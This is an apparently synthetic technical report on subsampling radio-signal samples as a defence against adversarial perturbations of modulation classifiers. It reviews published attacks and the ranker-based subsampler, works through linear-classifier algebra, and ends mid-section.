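# Input subsampling as a defence against adversarial perturbations

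## Adversarial perturbations, radio signals and the selection of samples

Input subsampling means giving a classifier only some of the measurements that make up a signal. Radio engineers adopted it to save hardware and computing time. It may also serve as a defence, because tampering with a measurement has no effect on a classifier that never receives it. The amount of protection depends on what the attacker knows about how the measurements are selected. Most of the experiments concern neural networks that recognise a radio signal's modulation, which is the way the signal carries information.

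### Adversarial perturbations

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from an input x, which is a list of numbers, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change computed so that the network classifies x correctly but x + δ wrongly. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Random noise of the same size usually does much less harm because it does not follow the directions in which the scores change fastest.

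Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the three common measures. The L0 norm is the number of positions changed, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (Euclidean length), and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. For example, adding 0.01 to every number in an input of 256 numbers gives an L0 norm of 256, an L2 norm of 0.16 and an L∞ norm of 0.01. Adding 0.16 to just one number gives the same L2 norm, but an L0 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 0.16. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, call the L2 norm the natural choice because it accounts for the perturbation's power, which is limited by what the transmitter can supply.

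To find a perturbation, an attacker uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes the gradient of a loss L (a number that is large when the network is wrong) with respect to the network's weights, and then changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker holds the weights still and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a small change r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r · ∇L(x),

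so the loss rises fastest when r points along the gradient. With an L2 limit the best single step is the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. With an L∞ limit it is the sign of the gradient, so that every number moves by the full allowance. Several small steps, with a fresh gradient each time, generally do better than one large step. Sadeghi and Larsson refine the single step in another way: for each class they search for the shortest step along the gradient that changes the network's answer, and they keep the class that needs the least.

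### The Carlini-Wagner objective

The two main radio experiments on subsampling both use an attack from Carlini and Wagner, who turn the search into one minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm (squared, in the L2 version), c is a positive constant, and f measures how far the input still is from misclassification. For a target class t,

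f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for class i. If the best rival class has a logit of 5 and the target has 3, then f is 2; once the target draws level, f is 0 and there is nothing more to gain from pushing. In words: find the smallest change that lifts the target class to the top. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. In a test on handwritten digits the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but used larger changes than it needed. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works.

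In this formula, Z stands for logits. Yi and El Gamal (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling*, print the same formula but describe Z as a softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities. The difference matters because when Carlini and Wagner used probabilities in the formula, the attack reached a randomly chosen target in 44 to 74 per cent of attempts on the digits, depending on how they kept pixel values within range. With logits, it succeeded every time. The description in the radio paper may be only a wording error, but if the code followed it, the attack was weaker than the version that uses logits.

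### Modulation classification and the jammer

A transmitter sends information by varying a carrier wave, and the modulation type specifies how the wave varies. Amplitude shift keying varies the wave's strength, frequency shift keying its frequency, and phase shift keying its phase, while quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies both strength and phase. A receiver must know the modulation type to recover the message. Automatic modulation classification infers it from the received wave alone. *Fast Deep Learning for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Ramjee, Ju and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in software-defined radios, which can then adapt to different systems without extra control messages, and in military receivers that have to identify hostile signals. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds tracing interference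 in crowded frequency bands.

The receiver describes the wave at each instant by two numbers, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q, which together form one sample. They are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number whose length gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. Much of this work uses the RadioML2016.10b dataset, in which a sliding window cuts the simulated signal into stretches of 128 samples. Each stretch is one example for the classifier, stored as an array with two rows, I and Q, and 128 columns. The simulation takes eight samples per transmitted symbol, so an example spans about sixteen symbols. The classifier has to assign each example to one of ten modulation types.

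Noise makes this harder, and its relative strength is measured by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers state SNR in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at −20 dB the noise is a hundred times stronger. RadioML2016.10b covers −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, with equal numbers of examples at each value.

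An attacker with a transmitter can add a perturbation by broadcasting it, because radio waves superimpose and the receiver gets the signal plus the perturbation, x + δ. Sadeghi and Larsson tried this in simulation against a published modulation classifier. When the perturbation had about the same power as the background noise, the classifier got every example wrong. That attacker knew the exact signal, the classifier's parameters and the timing to the sample. Sadeghi and Larsson then dropped these strong assumptions. They built a universal perturbation, one fixed waveform for all inputs, which cut accuracy by half at a tenth of the signal's power. A universal waveform computed on a different network and shifted at random in time reduced accuracy nearly as much.

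Real channels make these attacks harder. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) still assumes that the perturbation arrives in step with the legitimate signal. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports simulations with noise added after the perturbation. Universal perturbations lost all their effect as this noise grew, but a perturbation computed by repeated gradient steps still worked in heavy noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, still describe the threat as a serious obstacle to deployment.

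### Why engineers discard samples

Subsampling began as a way to shorten training and avoid the demanding hardware that fast sampling requires, particularly over wide frequency bands. Ramjee, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Wrapper Subsampling for Deep Modulation Classification*, note that even a simple network took about 40 minutes to train on three graphics processors, which is a problem if a radio must retrain whenever its surroundings change. In the 2019 work, training time fell roughly in proportion to the length of the input. In the 2020 paper it fell less steeply, from 1,186 seconds with all 128 samples to 890 with half of them and 445 with a sixteenth.

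A receiver can discard some samples because the samples carry overlapping information. The Nyquist rate is the lowest regular sampling rate that preserves a signal of a given bandwidth, and the dataset's sampling rate is about six times that. A receiver can therefore keep only every fourth sample and stay above the Nyquist rate.

The idea that subsampling might also defend against attacks came from considering this work alongside the work on attacks. Yi and El Gamal observed that an attacker must make an assumption about which samples the classifier receives before computing a gradient, and that this assumption may be wrong. Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) offer a different reason in *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor*. They suggest that subsampling regularises a network, meaning that it discourages the network from relying on accidental detail, and they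 liken it to data compression, which had shown some success against attacks on image classifiers.

Suppose a receiver keeps 64 of 128 samples and the attacker has a fixed L2 budget. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, half its energy falls on samples that the receiver discards. An attacker who knows which samples survive can put all the energy there, which doubles the perturbation energy in those samples. Similarly, under an L0 budget of five samples, this attacker will alter five that the receiver keeps. An L∞ budget limits the change to each sample separately, so discarding half the samples removes half the places to attack, whatever the attacker knows, but it also removes half the evidence that the classifier could have used.

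### Four kinds of selection

The simplest subsamplers follow a fixed rule. The uniform subsampler, for instance, keeps every second or every fourth sample. The rule does not depend on the signal, so no perturbation can change which samples the subsampler keeps.

A subsampler can instead learn its index set, the list of positions to keep, from training data. In 2020, Ramjee and colleagues did this with trained networks that rank the positions. The list is fixed after training, so a perturbation cannot change it, just as it cannot change a fixed rule. However, they learned a separate list for each SNR value. If a receiver estimated the SNR from the incoming signal to choose its list, an attacker would have some influence over the choice, but only among the stored lists.

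The receiver can instead compute the selection afresh for each input. In magnitude ranking, which Ramjee and colleagues tested in 2019, it keeps the samples with the largest magnitude, so a perturbation can change the selection. If the weakest sample kept has magnitude 0.51 and the strongest one discarded has 0.49, raising the discarded sample's magnitude by 0.03 swaps them. An attacker can use this to push useful samples out or bring harmful ones in. Ordinary gradients don't reflect such swaps, because the ranking stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. An attack that only follows the gradient can therefore make the defence look better than it is.

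The last option is to draw the sample positions at random. If the draw does not depend on the signal, a perturbation cannot influence it. The random subsampler of 2019 drew its positions once and used them for every training and test example, so they formed a fixed index set that an attacker could in principle discover. If the receiver instead draws new positions for every input, an attacker cannot discover them in advance but can still prepare for the average draw.

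### What the attacker knows

An informed attacker knows the classifier's design, its training data and the subsampler in use, while a guessing attacker knows the first two but has to guess the subsampler. Yi and El Gamal call these attacks "white-box" and "black-box", and Jameel and colleagues call them "Mod+SubSamp" and "Mod". Both labels for the guessing attacker suggest that it knows less than it does, because in both experiments its guess always has the right number of samples and comes from the same list of five subsamplers that the defender uses.

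The informed attacker in Yi and El Gamal's 2021 work knows less than "white-box" usually implies. Carlini and Wagner use the term for complete access to the network, including every parameter. Yi and El Gamal instead trained a surrogate classifier, a second network of the same design, and computed the perturbations on it. This method relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal waveform transferred between networks of quite different designs. However, transfer is seldom perfect, so part of any robustness measured this way may come from the mismatch between the surrogate and the target network.

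A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better method may find a damaging perturbation that the first one missed. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, is the standard example. It had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found that the retraining had made the logits around a hundred times larger, so that after the softmax the gradients were small enough for the computer to round them to zero. Most of the old attacks had no usable gradients to follow, but the damaging perturbations still existed. Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks, one for each norm, and these succeeded every time.

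Researchers judge a defence by an adaptive attack, which is designed against the whole defended system. When the index set is known, the attack has to concentrate on the samples the receiver keeps. If the receiver chooses samples based on each input, the attack must also try to change that choice. If the receiver chooses at random, the attack must account for the randomness.

### Accuracy and the drop in accuracy

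Two numbers describe how a classifier fares under attack, and they can favour different systems. The first is the share of examples it still gets right. The second is how much it has lost compared with its accuracy when nobody attacks. Here is an invented case:

| System | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 96% | 86% | 10 points |
| Half the samples | 82% | 78% | 4 points |

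The subsampled system loses less than half as much accuracy, but it is still the worse classifier in both conditions. Subsampling had already removed most of the accuracy that the attack would have removed. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input scores 10 per cent on ten equally common modulation types, and no attack can lower its score. Dividing the drop by the original accuracy, as Yi and El Gamal do, does not solve the problem. The two systems above lose 10.4 and 4.9 per cent of their original accuracy, so the ranking is still misleading.

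Averaging accuracy over the whole SNR range makes every drop look smaller than it is on a clear signal, because at −20 dB noise has already left a classifier little accuracy to lose. Liu and colleagues report accuracy on clean and attacked examples separately, and their results show why both are needed. Their defence removes noise from the signal before classification. As they made the removal gentler, accuracy on clean examples kept rising, but accuracy under repeated-gradient attacks rose at first and then fell.

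## How ranker models and the holistic subsampler choose samples

Most of the learned subsamplers in the radio experiments with attackers come from the 2020 preprint by Ramjee and colleagues, which a journal published in revised form in 2021. Ramjee and colleagues did not consider an attacker. In their method, neural networks rank the positions in an example, a rule merges the rankings into one set of positions, and a tree search is used instead where the merged ranking performs badly.

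The "wrapper" in the paper's title comes from feature selection, the problem of choosing which inputs a model should receive. A wrapper method judges inputs by running a model on them, while a filter method scores them with a statistic and doesn't use the model. A small test in the preprint suggests why a statistic for each position would be a poor guide here. Ramjee and colleagues trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the mean and variance of each input number within each class and ignores how the numbers relate to one another. At 18 dB it distinguished 16-QAM from 64-QAM (QAM with 16 or 64 different signal points) in 51 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. The difference between these two types lies in the relations between samples, which a neural network can detect.

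### Ranking by removal

A ranker model is a classifier that has already learned to recognise modulation from complete examples of 128 samples. Ramjee and colleagues call the procedure built around one ranker a Subsampler Net. It runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples with the same SNR. Set the sample at one position to zero in every example, both the I and the Q value.
2. Run the ranker on the batch, note its accuracy, and restore the sample.
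3. Do the same for every other position.
4. Add to the list the position whose removal left the lowest accuracy, and set it to zero for good.
5. Repeat with the remaining positions until the list is long enough.

Zeroing imitates removal because a zero contributes nothing to the network's first layer, whatever the weights are. The method worked better once each sample was normalised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes zero the average value.

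The repetition in step 5 matters because a sample's importance depends on which other samples are missing. Suppose a ranker scores 90 per cent on a signal of three samples. Its score falls to 88 per cent without sample 1, 85 without sample 2 and 89 without sample 3. Removing sample 2 lowers the score most, so sample 2 goes on the list. With sample 2 gone, removing sample 1 lowers the score to 80 per cent and removing sample 3 lowers it to 76. Sample 3 therefore goes on the list next, although it looked the least important in the first round.

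This takes many evaluations. The first round needs 128, the next 127, and so on, so keeping k of d samples takes

d + (d − 1) + … + (d − k + 1) = k(2d − k + 1)/2

measurements of accuracy. For 64 of 128 samples that is 6,176, against 128 for a single ranking with no repetition. Three rankers and twenty SNR levels bring the total to 370,560, before any merging.

The ranker's weights stay fixed, so each measurement needs only a forward pass, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. However, the ranker was trained on complete signals, and by the last round almost half of its input is zeros. In a few experiments reported in the journal version, Ramjee and colleagues instead retrained the ranker for every combination. At rates of 1/2 and 1/4, the training time rose about tenfold, while average accuracy improved by less than 0.25 per cent. Jameel and colleagues nevertheless retrain the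 ranker after each selection in their 2024 variant.

The procedure tests the selected samples only indirectly. In the last round, the ranker uses mostly samples that the receiver will later discard, and it never uses the selected samples alone. A position is listed because the ranker performs badly without it, which does not guarantee that the listed positions are enough to classify a signal. For example, when two neighbouring samples have nearly the same content, removing either one barely affects the ranker's performance while the other is present, so neither ranks high. Once one is listed and set to zero, the ranker has to rely on the other, which is then likely to be listed too. The receiver then keeps both, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Many neighbouring samples are near duplicates in a signal sampled at six times the Nyquist rate.

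The Subsampler Net is also a greedy search for an attack, which complicates its use as a defence. The attack zeroes the same k positions in every signal to lower accuracy as much as possible, with an L0 budget of k samples. The receiver then keeps exactly the positions where this interference harmed the ranker most. The final classifier has different weights, trained on those positions alone, so it may not share the ranker's weak points, but the selection process does nothing to avoid them.

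### Merging three rankers

Ramjee and colleagues use three rankers. The first is a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the signal. The second, the CLDNN, adds a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. The third is a residual network (ResNet), a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. On complete signals at high SNR, their accuracy is 83.8, 88.5 and 92 per cent respectively.

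They also tried a network made up only of LSTM layers, which showed that a good classifier is not necessarily a good ranker. It classified complete signals well but deteriorated badly when samples were missing, so they left it out. They attribute the deterioration to its reliance on correlations over time, which losing a few samples can destroy.

The holistic subsampler merges the three lists by sorting the positions into tiers according to how many rankers selected them. Suppose the receiver is to keep three samples, and that the CNN selects positions {1, 4, 7}, the CLDNN {1, 4, 9} and the ResNet {1, 7, 12}:

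| Tier | Selected by | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three rankers | 1 |
| 2 | two rankers | 4 and 7 |
| 3 | one ranker | 9 and 12 |

The subsampler adds position 1 to the final list, sets it to zero throughout the training set, and starts again to find the next position. If the rankers' other selections stay the same, tier 1 is now empty, and positions 4 and 7 from tier 2 complete the list. In a real run, removing position 1 may change the rankings, and position 9 could move into a higher tier.

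Within a tier, the subsampler ranks positions by the sum of the relevant rankers' accuracies after the position is removed, lowest first. This rule favours positions whose rankers are less accurate to begin with, a bias that the paper does not discuss. Suppose that removing either position 4 or position 7 lowers every ranker's accuracy by exactly one percentage point. The sum for position 4, from the CNN and the CLDNN, is 82.8 + 87.5 = 170.3. The sum for position 7, from the CNN and the ResNet, is 82.8 + 91 = 173.8. Position 4 comes first only because the CLDNN is a weaker classifier than the ResNet. Adding up the drops in accuracy would have avoided this.

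The case for merging the three rankers' lists is that no single ranker was best at every subsampling rate and SNR, and the merged list did better than any of the three alone. For the journal version, Ramjee and colleagues also ran the complete method without the CLDNN. Accuracy dropped at certain SNR values even with the tree search, which they take as a reason to keep the CLDNN.

### Searching beyond the greedy choice

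Both the Subsampler Net and the holistic subsampler are greedy. They take the best position at each step and never revise that choice, so they can miss samples that are valuable only together, such as two samples one symbol apart that reveal a jump in phase.

Ramjee and colleagues therefore add an ε-greedy search, in which ε is the fraction of all positions that the search considers at each step. The search is not random, unlike the usual ε-greedy algorithm, where ε is the probability of making a random choice instead of the best one. With 128 positions and ε = 2/128, the search considers the best two positions at each step, so the possible selections form a binary tree. The left branch takes the best position and the right branch takes the second best. The subsampler ranks the remaining positions again after each choice. With ε = 1/128, the search considers only the best position and is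 the same as the plain holistic subsampler.

In an invented example, the method keeps two samples and considers two branches at each step. The ranking puts position 9 first and position 20 second. Once 9 is removed, positions 4 and 31 rank highest, in that order; once 20 is removed, position 28 ranks highest. The plain method returns {9, 4}. The search is the only stage of the method that tests the samples the receiver will keep. It trains a ResNet on {9, 4} and finds an accuracy of 60 per cent. If that is too low, it moves one leaf to the right and tries {9, 31}, which gives 61 per cent, and then {20, 28}, which gives 75 per cent.

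The algorithm judges whether accuracy is too low by working upwards from −20 dB and comparing each SNR level with the one before, since a cleaner signal should be easier to classify. If accuracy fails to rise, the algorithm doubles ε and searches a wider tree. It stops at the first selection that beats the previous level, so the resulting index set is acceptable but not necessarily the best.

The number of leaves grows as (εd)ᵏ. Keeping 8 samples gives 256 leaves with two branches and 65,536 with four. Keeping 64 samples with two branches would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far too many to search. In the experiments, the plain method's accuracy dipped only at the lowest rates. At a rate of 1/16 it fell on the way up to −12, 4 and 8 dB, and at 1/32 on the way up to −12, 2 and 10 dB. Using two branches fixed three of these six dips, while the two at −12 dB and the one at 2 dB needed four branches.

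In the journal version, Ramjee and colleagues attribute the dips to overfitting by the rankers, which may treat a position as important because of an accident in the training data that does not recur in the test data. This explanation fits awkwardly with the paper's suggestion to train the ranker past the point where training normally stops to prevent overfitting, for tasks on which even the best classifiers are not very accurate. In a toy network with two input features, longer training widened the gap between the weights of the useful feature and those of the less useful one. A wider gap separates the features more clearly, but it does not make the ranking more likely to hold on new signals.

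### Simpler ways to choose

Ramjee and colleagues compared their method with four rules that need much less computation: uniform selection, random selection, magnitude ranking, and a rule based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training examples vary most.

In 2019, Ramjee and colleagues compressed the signal using principal components, so each number passed to the classifier was a weighted sum of all the samples in the example. This shortened the input without discarding any samples, so an attacker could still influence the classifier through every position. In 2020, they turned the analysis into a subsampler by keeping only the positions with the largest total weight in the components.

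Unlike the learned index sets, magnitude ranking selects different positions for each example, which gives an attacker some influence over the selection. It also requires the receiver to measure every sample to find the strongest ones, whereas with a fixed list the receiver can measure only the listed samples. Finally, the kept samples stay in their original order but no longer come from known times, so the classifier cannot distinguish neighbouring samples that were one time step apart from those that were ten apart.

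In 2019, the best simple rule depended on how many samples remained. At rates of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which lie above or near the Nyquist rate, uniform selection did best, followed by magnitude ranking and then random selection. At 1/16 and 1/32, random selection did better than uniform selection, probably because of aliasing. When evenly spaced samples are too far apart, waves of different frequencies can produce identical values, and irregular spacing makes this less likely. Magnitude ranking did even better than random selection at these two rates, except with the LSTM network.

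The 2020 preprint reports that the learned subsampler beat all four simple rules at every SNR and every rate. It also reports that random selection was the best of the four at low rates, whereas Ramjee and colleagues had found in 2019 that magnitude ranking was significantly better than random selection at those rates. Neither version of the later paper mentions the discrepancy.

The comparison also favours the learned method because that method uses the true SNR of every example to look up the right index set, while the uniform and random rules do not use the SNR. A fairer comparison would use a learned subsampler with a single index set for all SNR levels. In a later test by Yi and El Gamal, uniform selection beat the learned subsamplers, with and without an attack.

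Ramjee and colleagues also compared their method with four established feature-selection methods, and it again performed best. The most similar of the four, the Feature Quality Index, also disturbs the inputs of a trained model but ranks them only once. Ramjee and colleagues conclude that the inputs must be ranked again after each removal. The invented case of three samples above shows how re-ranking could help, but their comparison does not isolate its effect, because the Feature Quality Index also measures squared error instead of accuracy and lacks the merging and the tree search.

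### Accuracy without an attacker

After selecting the index sets, Ramjee and colleagues trained a ResNet on the remaining samples of the RadioML2016.10b dataset. They used only training data for the selection. The results at 18 dB, the cleanest signals in the dataset, were these:

| Samples kept | Rate | Accuracy at 18 dB | Training epochs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | all | 91.49% | 37 | 1,186 s |
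| 64 | 1/2 | 99.27% | 33 | 890 s |
| 32 | 1/4 | 99.13% | 29 | 704 s |
| 16 | 1/8 | 97.94% | 27 | 590 s |
| 8 | 1/16 | 92.67% | 26 | 445 s |
| 4 | 1/32 | 71.14% | 24 | 280 s |

Discarding half of the 128 samples cut the error rate from 8.51 to 0.73 per cent. Even 8 samples, which span fewer symbols than the full 128, did slightly better than the complete signal. The classifier needed 20 samples, about the Nyquist rate, to keep its accuracy above 99 per cent.

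The times cover only the final classifier, not the training of three rankers on complete signals or the hundreds of thousands of accuracy measurements. Ramjee and colleagues say that the selection has to run only occasionally, when the surroundings change significantly. The overall time saved therefore depends on how often a radio can reuse its old index sets when it retrains its classifier.

The gain in accuracy must come from how the network learns, since 64 of the samples cannot contain more information than all 128, and a network with the complete signal could in principle learn to ignore the other 64. Ramjee and colleagues believe that subsampling reduces overfitting, because with fewer inputs the network can separate the classes with simpler boundaries. Most errors on complete signals came from confusing 16-QAM with 64-QAM, or double-sideband amplitude modulation (AM-DSB) with wideband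 frequency modulation (WBFM). After subsampling, the confusion within both pairs almost disappeared above 2 dB.

As evidence, they present plots that reduce the training examples to three dimensions, in which the two members of each pair separate better after subsampling. But overfitting is a failure on new data, so comparing training and test accuracy with and without subsampling would have been a more direct check. The 2019 work offers some independent support, since plain uniform halving also raised the ResNet's accuracy there at 2 to 10 dB, though it lowered accuracy at −20 to 0 dB.

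Later work on the dataset is a reason to be cautious about the 99 per cent figure. *HFEMCNet* (2026) compares its new classifier with older designs that use every sample. Eleven of these score between 84.0 and 93.5 per cent on RadioML2016.10b at 18 dB. If too many inputs were the main obstacle to accuracy, one might expect some of these designs to have overcome it in other ways.

AM-DSB and WBFM should also be hard to separate because the simulation produces both from recorded speech, which contains pauses. The review *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that every model it tested mistook many WBFM examples for AM-DSB, and attributes this to the pauses. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) explains that during silence both signals shrink to a bare carrier wave and become indistinguishable. Its classifier recognised fewer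 than half of the WBFM examples even at 12 dB.

If that explanation is right, it limits the accuracy a classifier can reach. Suppose that half of the examples of both types are silent. The two types make up a fifth of the dataset, so a tenth of all examples would be ambiguous. A classifier can only guess on these and would get half of them wrong, which limits its overall accuracy to 95 per cent. An accuracy of 99.27 per cent is possible only if at most about 7 per cent of the AM-DSB and WBFM examples are ambiguous in this way. Since less overfitting could not by itself allow the network to separate identical signals, either silence accounts for much less of the confusion than the later papers suggest, or the simulation leaves some other trace of the modulation type that subsampling helped the network to find.

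It is also unclear what a learned, fixed list of positions could capture about a radio signal, which has no natural beginning. The dataset's examples were cut from simulated signals with a window that moves forward 64 samples, or exactly eight symbols, at a time, so examples from the same signal could all begin at the same point within a symbol. A learned list might then favour the middle of symbols, where the modulation shows most clearly. A receiver that starts recording at an arbitrary moment would not have this alignment. When Jameel and colleagues halved the number of samples on a newer dataset, accuracy without an attack fell.

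### A separate list for each noise level

The rankers selected nearly the same positions across batches at a given SNR, but the positions changed with the SNR. Ramjee and colleagues therefore learned a separate list of positions for each of the twenty SNR levels. They used a single ResNet for all twenty levels, so the same column of its input can hold samples from different times in the signal, depending on the SNR.

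For the journal version, Ramjee and colleagues compared the lists at a rate of 1/4, where each contains 32 positions. Lists for adjacent SNR levels, 2 dB apart, shared about 16 positions, whereas two random lists would share 8 on average. They also tried a single list for all SNR levels, but accuracy was lower across the whole range.

In all the other experiments, they assume that the receiver knows the SNR perfectly. A real receiver has to estimate it from the signal. They acknowledge that the small overlap makes the method vulnerable to slight errors in this estimate, but they do not measure how much a wrong list would reduce accuracy. The overlap alone is not enough to determine this, because two different lists might work almost equally well, particularly if the discarded samples have near-duplicates among the kept ones.

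An attacker might cause such errors deliberately, though neither version of the paper tests this. If a jammer transmits at the same power as the background noise and the receiver counts the jamming as noise, the measured noise power doubles and the SNR estimate falls by 3 dB. That is enough to select a list one or two levels away from the right one. The jamming would then disturb the samples that the classifier receives and also change which samples are selected. The attacker would need only enough transmit power to cause this second effect, not gradients. A receiver could prevent it by using one list for all SNR levels, but its accuracy would be lower, as Ramjee and colleagues measured.

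## Sparse front ends: when discarding part of the input can be shown to help

A linear classifier multiplies every input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a few lines of algebra show whether discarding samples protects it. The example below is original to this report. Modulation classifiers are not linear, but similar algebra underlies a 2018 theorem about a related defence that keeps a few components of the input and discards the rest.

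### A linear classifier with 128 samples

Suppose a signal has 128 samples, each equal to μ if the signal is in class A and −μ if it is in class B. The classifier gives every sample a weight of 1, so it adds up the samples and outputs A if the total is positive. A class A signal therefore has a score of 128μ, which is also its margin. An attack succeeds if it shifts the score towards B by more than the margin, so the ratio of shift to margin measures how dangerous the attack is.

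Let the perturbation have an L2 norm of at most ρ. Because the weights are equal, the best attack lowers every sample by the same amount, ρ/√128. The score falls by

128 × ρ/√128 = √128 × ρ ≈ 11.3ρ,

and the ratio is 11.3ρ/128μ, or 0.088ρ/μ.

If the receiver keeps only 64 samples, the margin halves to 64μ. If the attacker ignores the selection, the shift also halves, and the ratio is still 0.088ρ/μ. An attacker who knows which samples are kept can lower each of them by ρ/8, which reduces the score by 8ρ and raises the ratio to 0.125ρ/μ. Subsampling has then made the classifier easier to fool, because the perturbation needs a norm of only 8μ, compared with 11.3μ for the complete signal.

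With an L∞ limit of ε, both attackers move every sample by ε, so the ratio is ε/μ whether the classifier receives 128 samples or 64.

The result also depends on how the experimenter measures the perturbation budget. If the budget limits average power, and the experimenter averages over only the samples that the classifier receives, then keeping half the samples halves the allowed energy and reduces the norm from ρ to ρ/√2. The informed attacker's ratio drops from 0.125ρ/μ to 0.088ρ/μ, and the penalty for subsampling disappears.

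| Samples received | Total energy limited | Each change limited | Power over received samples limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.088ρ/μ | ε/μ | 0.088ρ/μ |
| 64, attacker ignores the selection | 0.088ρ/μ | ε/μ | 0.088ρ/μ |
| 64, attacker knows the selection | 0.125ρ/μ | ε/μ | 0.088ρ/μ |

The right count depends on the jammer's hardware. A transmitter already at its peak power cannot increase its power during the kept samples, so counting over those samples is fair. A jammer limited only in average power could stay silent during the discarded samples and double its power during the kept ones, but it would need timing accurate to the sample.

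An attacker who guesses the index set can do worse than one who ignores it. If the attacker puts all the energy on 64 guessed positions and the receiver keeps g of them, the ratio is 0.125 × g/64, in units of ρ/μ. Two random lists of 64 share 32 positions on average, which gives 0.063, less than the 0.088 the attacker would get by spreading the energy evenly. Guessing beats spreading only when at least 46 of the 64 positions are right. An experiment in which the attacker always commits to a single guess may therefore overstate the protection.

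Because of natural noise, discarding samples also reduces accuracy when there is no attack. If each sample carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, keeping only half the samples reduces the margin from 11.3μ/σ to 8μ/σ standard deviations of the score. For normally distributed noise and μ = 0.2σ, this raises the error rate without an attack from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent.

### The share of the margin that survives

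Equal samples are an unfavourable case for subsampling, because no choice of 64 is better than any other. Suppose instead that the weights are equal but the signal is stronger at some positions. Let r be the subsampling rate and s the share of the margin that comes from the kept samples. If each sample's change is limited, subsampling multiplies the largest possible shift by r and the margin by s, so the ratio of shift to margin changes by a factor of r/s. Subsampling therefore helps when s is greater than r, that is, when the kept samples contribute more than their proportional share of the margin.

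An informed attacker with an energy limit sets a higher bar. The factor is then √r/s, because concentrating the energy recovers part of what the receiver discarded. If the attacker may change only a fixed number of samples, each by a fixed amount, the factor is 1/s, because all the changes can move to samples that the receiver keeps. At a rate of 1/2, the kept samples must carry more than these shares of the margin before selection helps:

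| Limit on the attacker | Attacker ignores the selection | Attacker knows the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each sample | 50% | 50% |
| Total energy | 50% | 71% |
| Number of samples changed | 50% | 100% |

The kept samples can carry more than 100 per cent of the margin only if the discarded samples push the score towards the wrong class. If the kept half carries 80 per cent of the margin, an informed attacker's ratio of score change to margin falls by 37.5 per cent under a limit on the size of each change and by 12 per cent under an energy limit, but rises by 25 per cent under a limit on the number of samples changed. A neural network's margin does not divide neatly among its input samples, so experimenters have to measure accuracy under attack instead of calculating this share.

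Selection can also appear to help because the attack transfers poorly to the subsampled classifier. Suppose perturbations from a surrogate achieve 90 per cent of the best possible shift against the full-input classifier, but only 50 per cent against the subsampled one. The ratios in the equal-sample example become 0.080 and 0.063ρ/μ, so the subsampled classifier looks safer. It is safer against this attacker, but a better surrogate would remove the advantage.

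### Sparse signals and the front end

If the receiver selects something other than time samples, the part it keeps can carry nearly the whole margin. A basis is a set of N patterns whose weighted sums can reproduce any signal of N numbers, and the weights are the signal's coefficients. A signal is K-sparse in a basis if at most K of its coefficients are nonzero. For example, a pure tone fills all 128 time samples, but one or two coefficients describe it when the patterns are waves of suitable frequencies.

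Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, turn this into a defence they call a sparsifying front end. It computes the input's coefficients, keeps the K with the largest magnitude, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an input of the original length for the classifier.

The theorems assume that the clean signal is exactly K-sparse in a known orthonormal basis, whose patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Under this assumption, the front end leaves a clean signal unchanged, so the classifier loses none of its margin. The attacker can change each input value by at most ε (an L∞ limit).

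They also assume that the perturbation does not change which coefficients the front end keeps. They prove a sufficient condition for this:

λ/ε > 2M,

where λ is the magnitude of the smallest coefficient kept and M is the largest L1 norm of any pattern, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A perturbation within the limit can move a coefficient by at most εM. It might lower a kept coefficient by that much and raise a discarded one from zero by the same amount, but if λ exceeds 2εM the two cannot change places. Marzi and colleagues call this the high-SNR regime, although the "noise" in their ratio is the attacker's perturbation and not the background noise of a radio channel.

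### Why the perturbation loses its force

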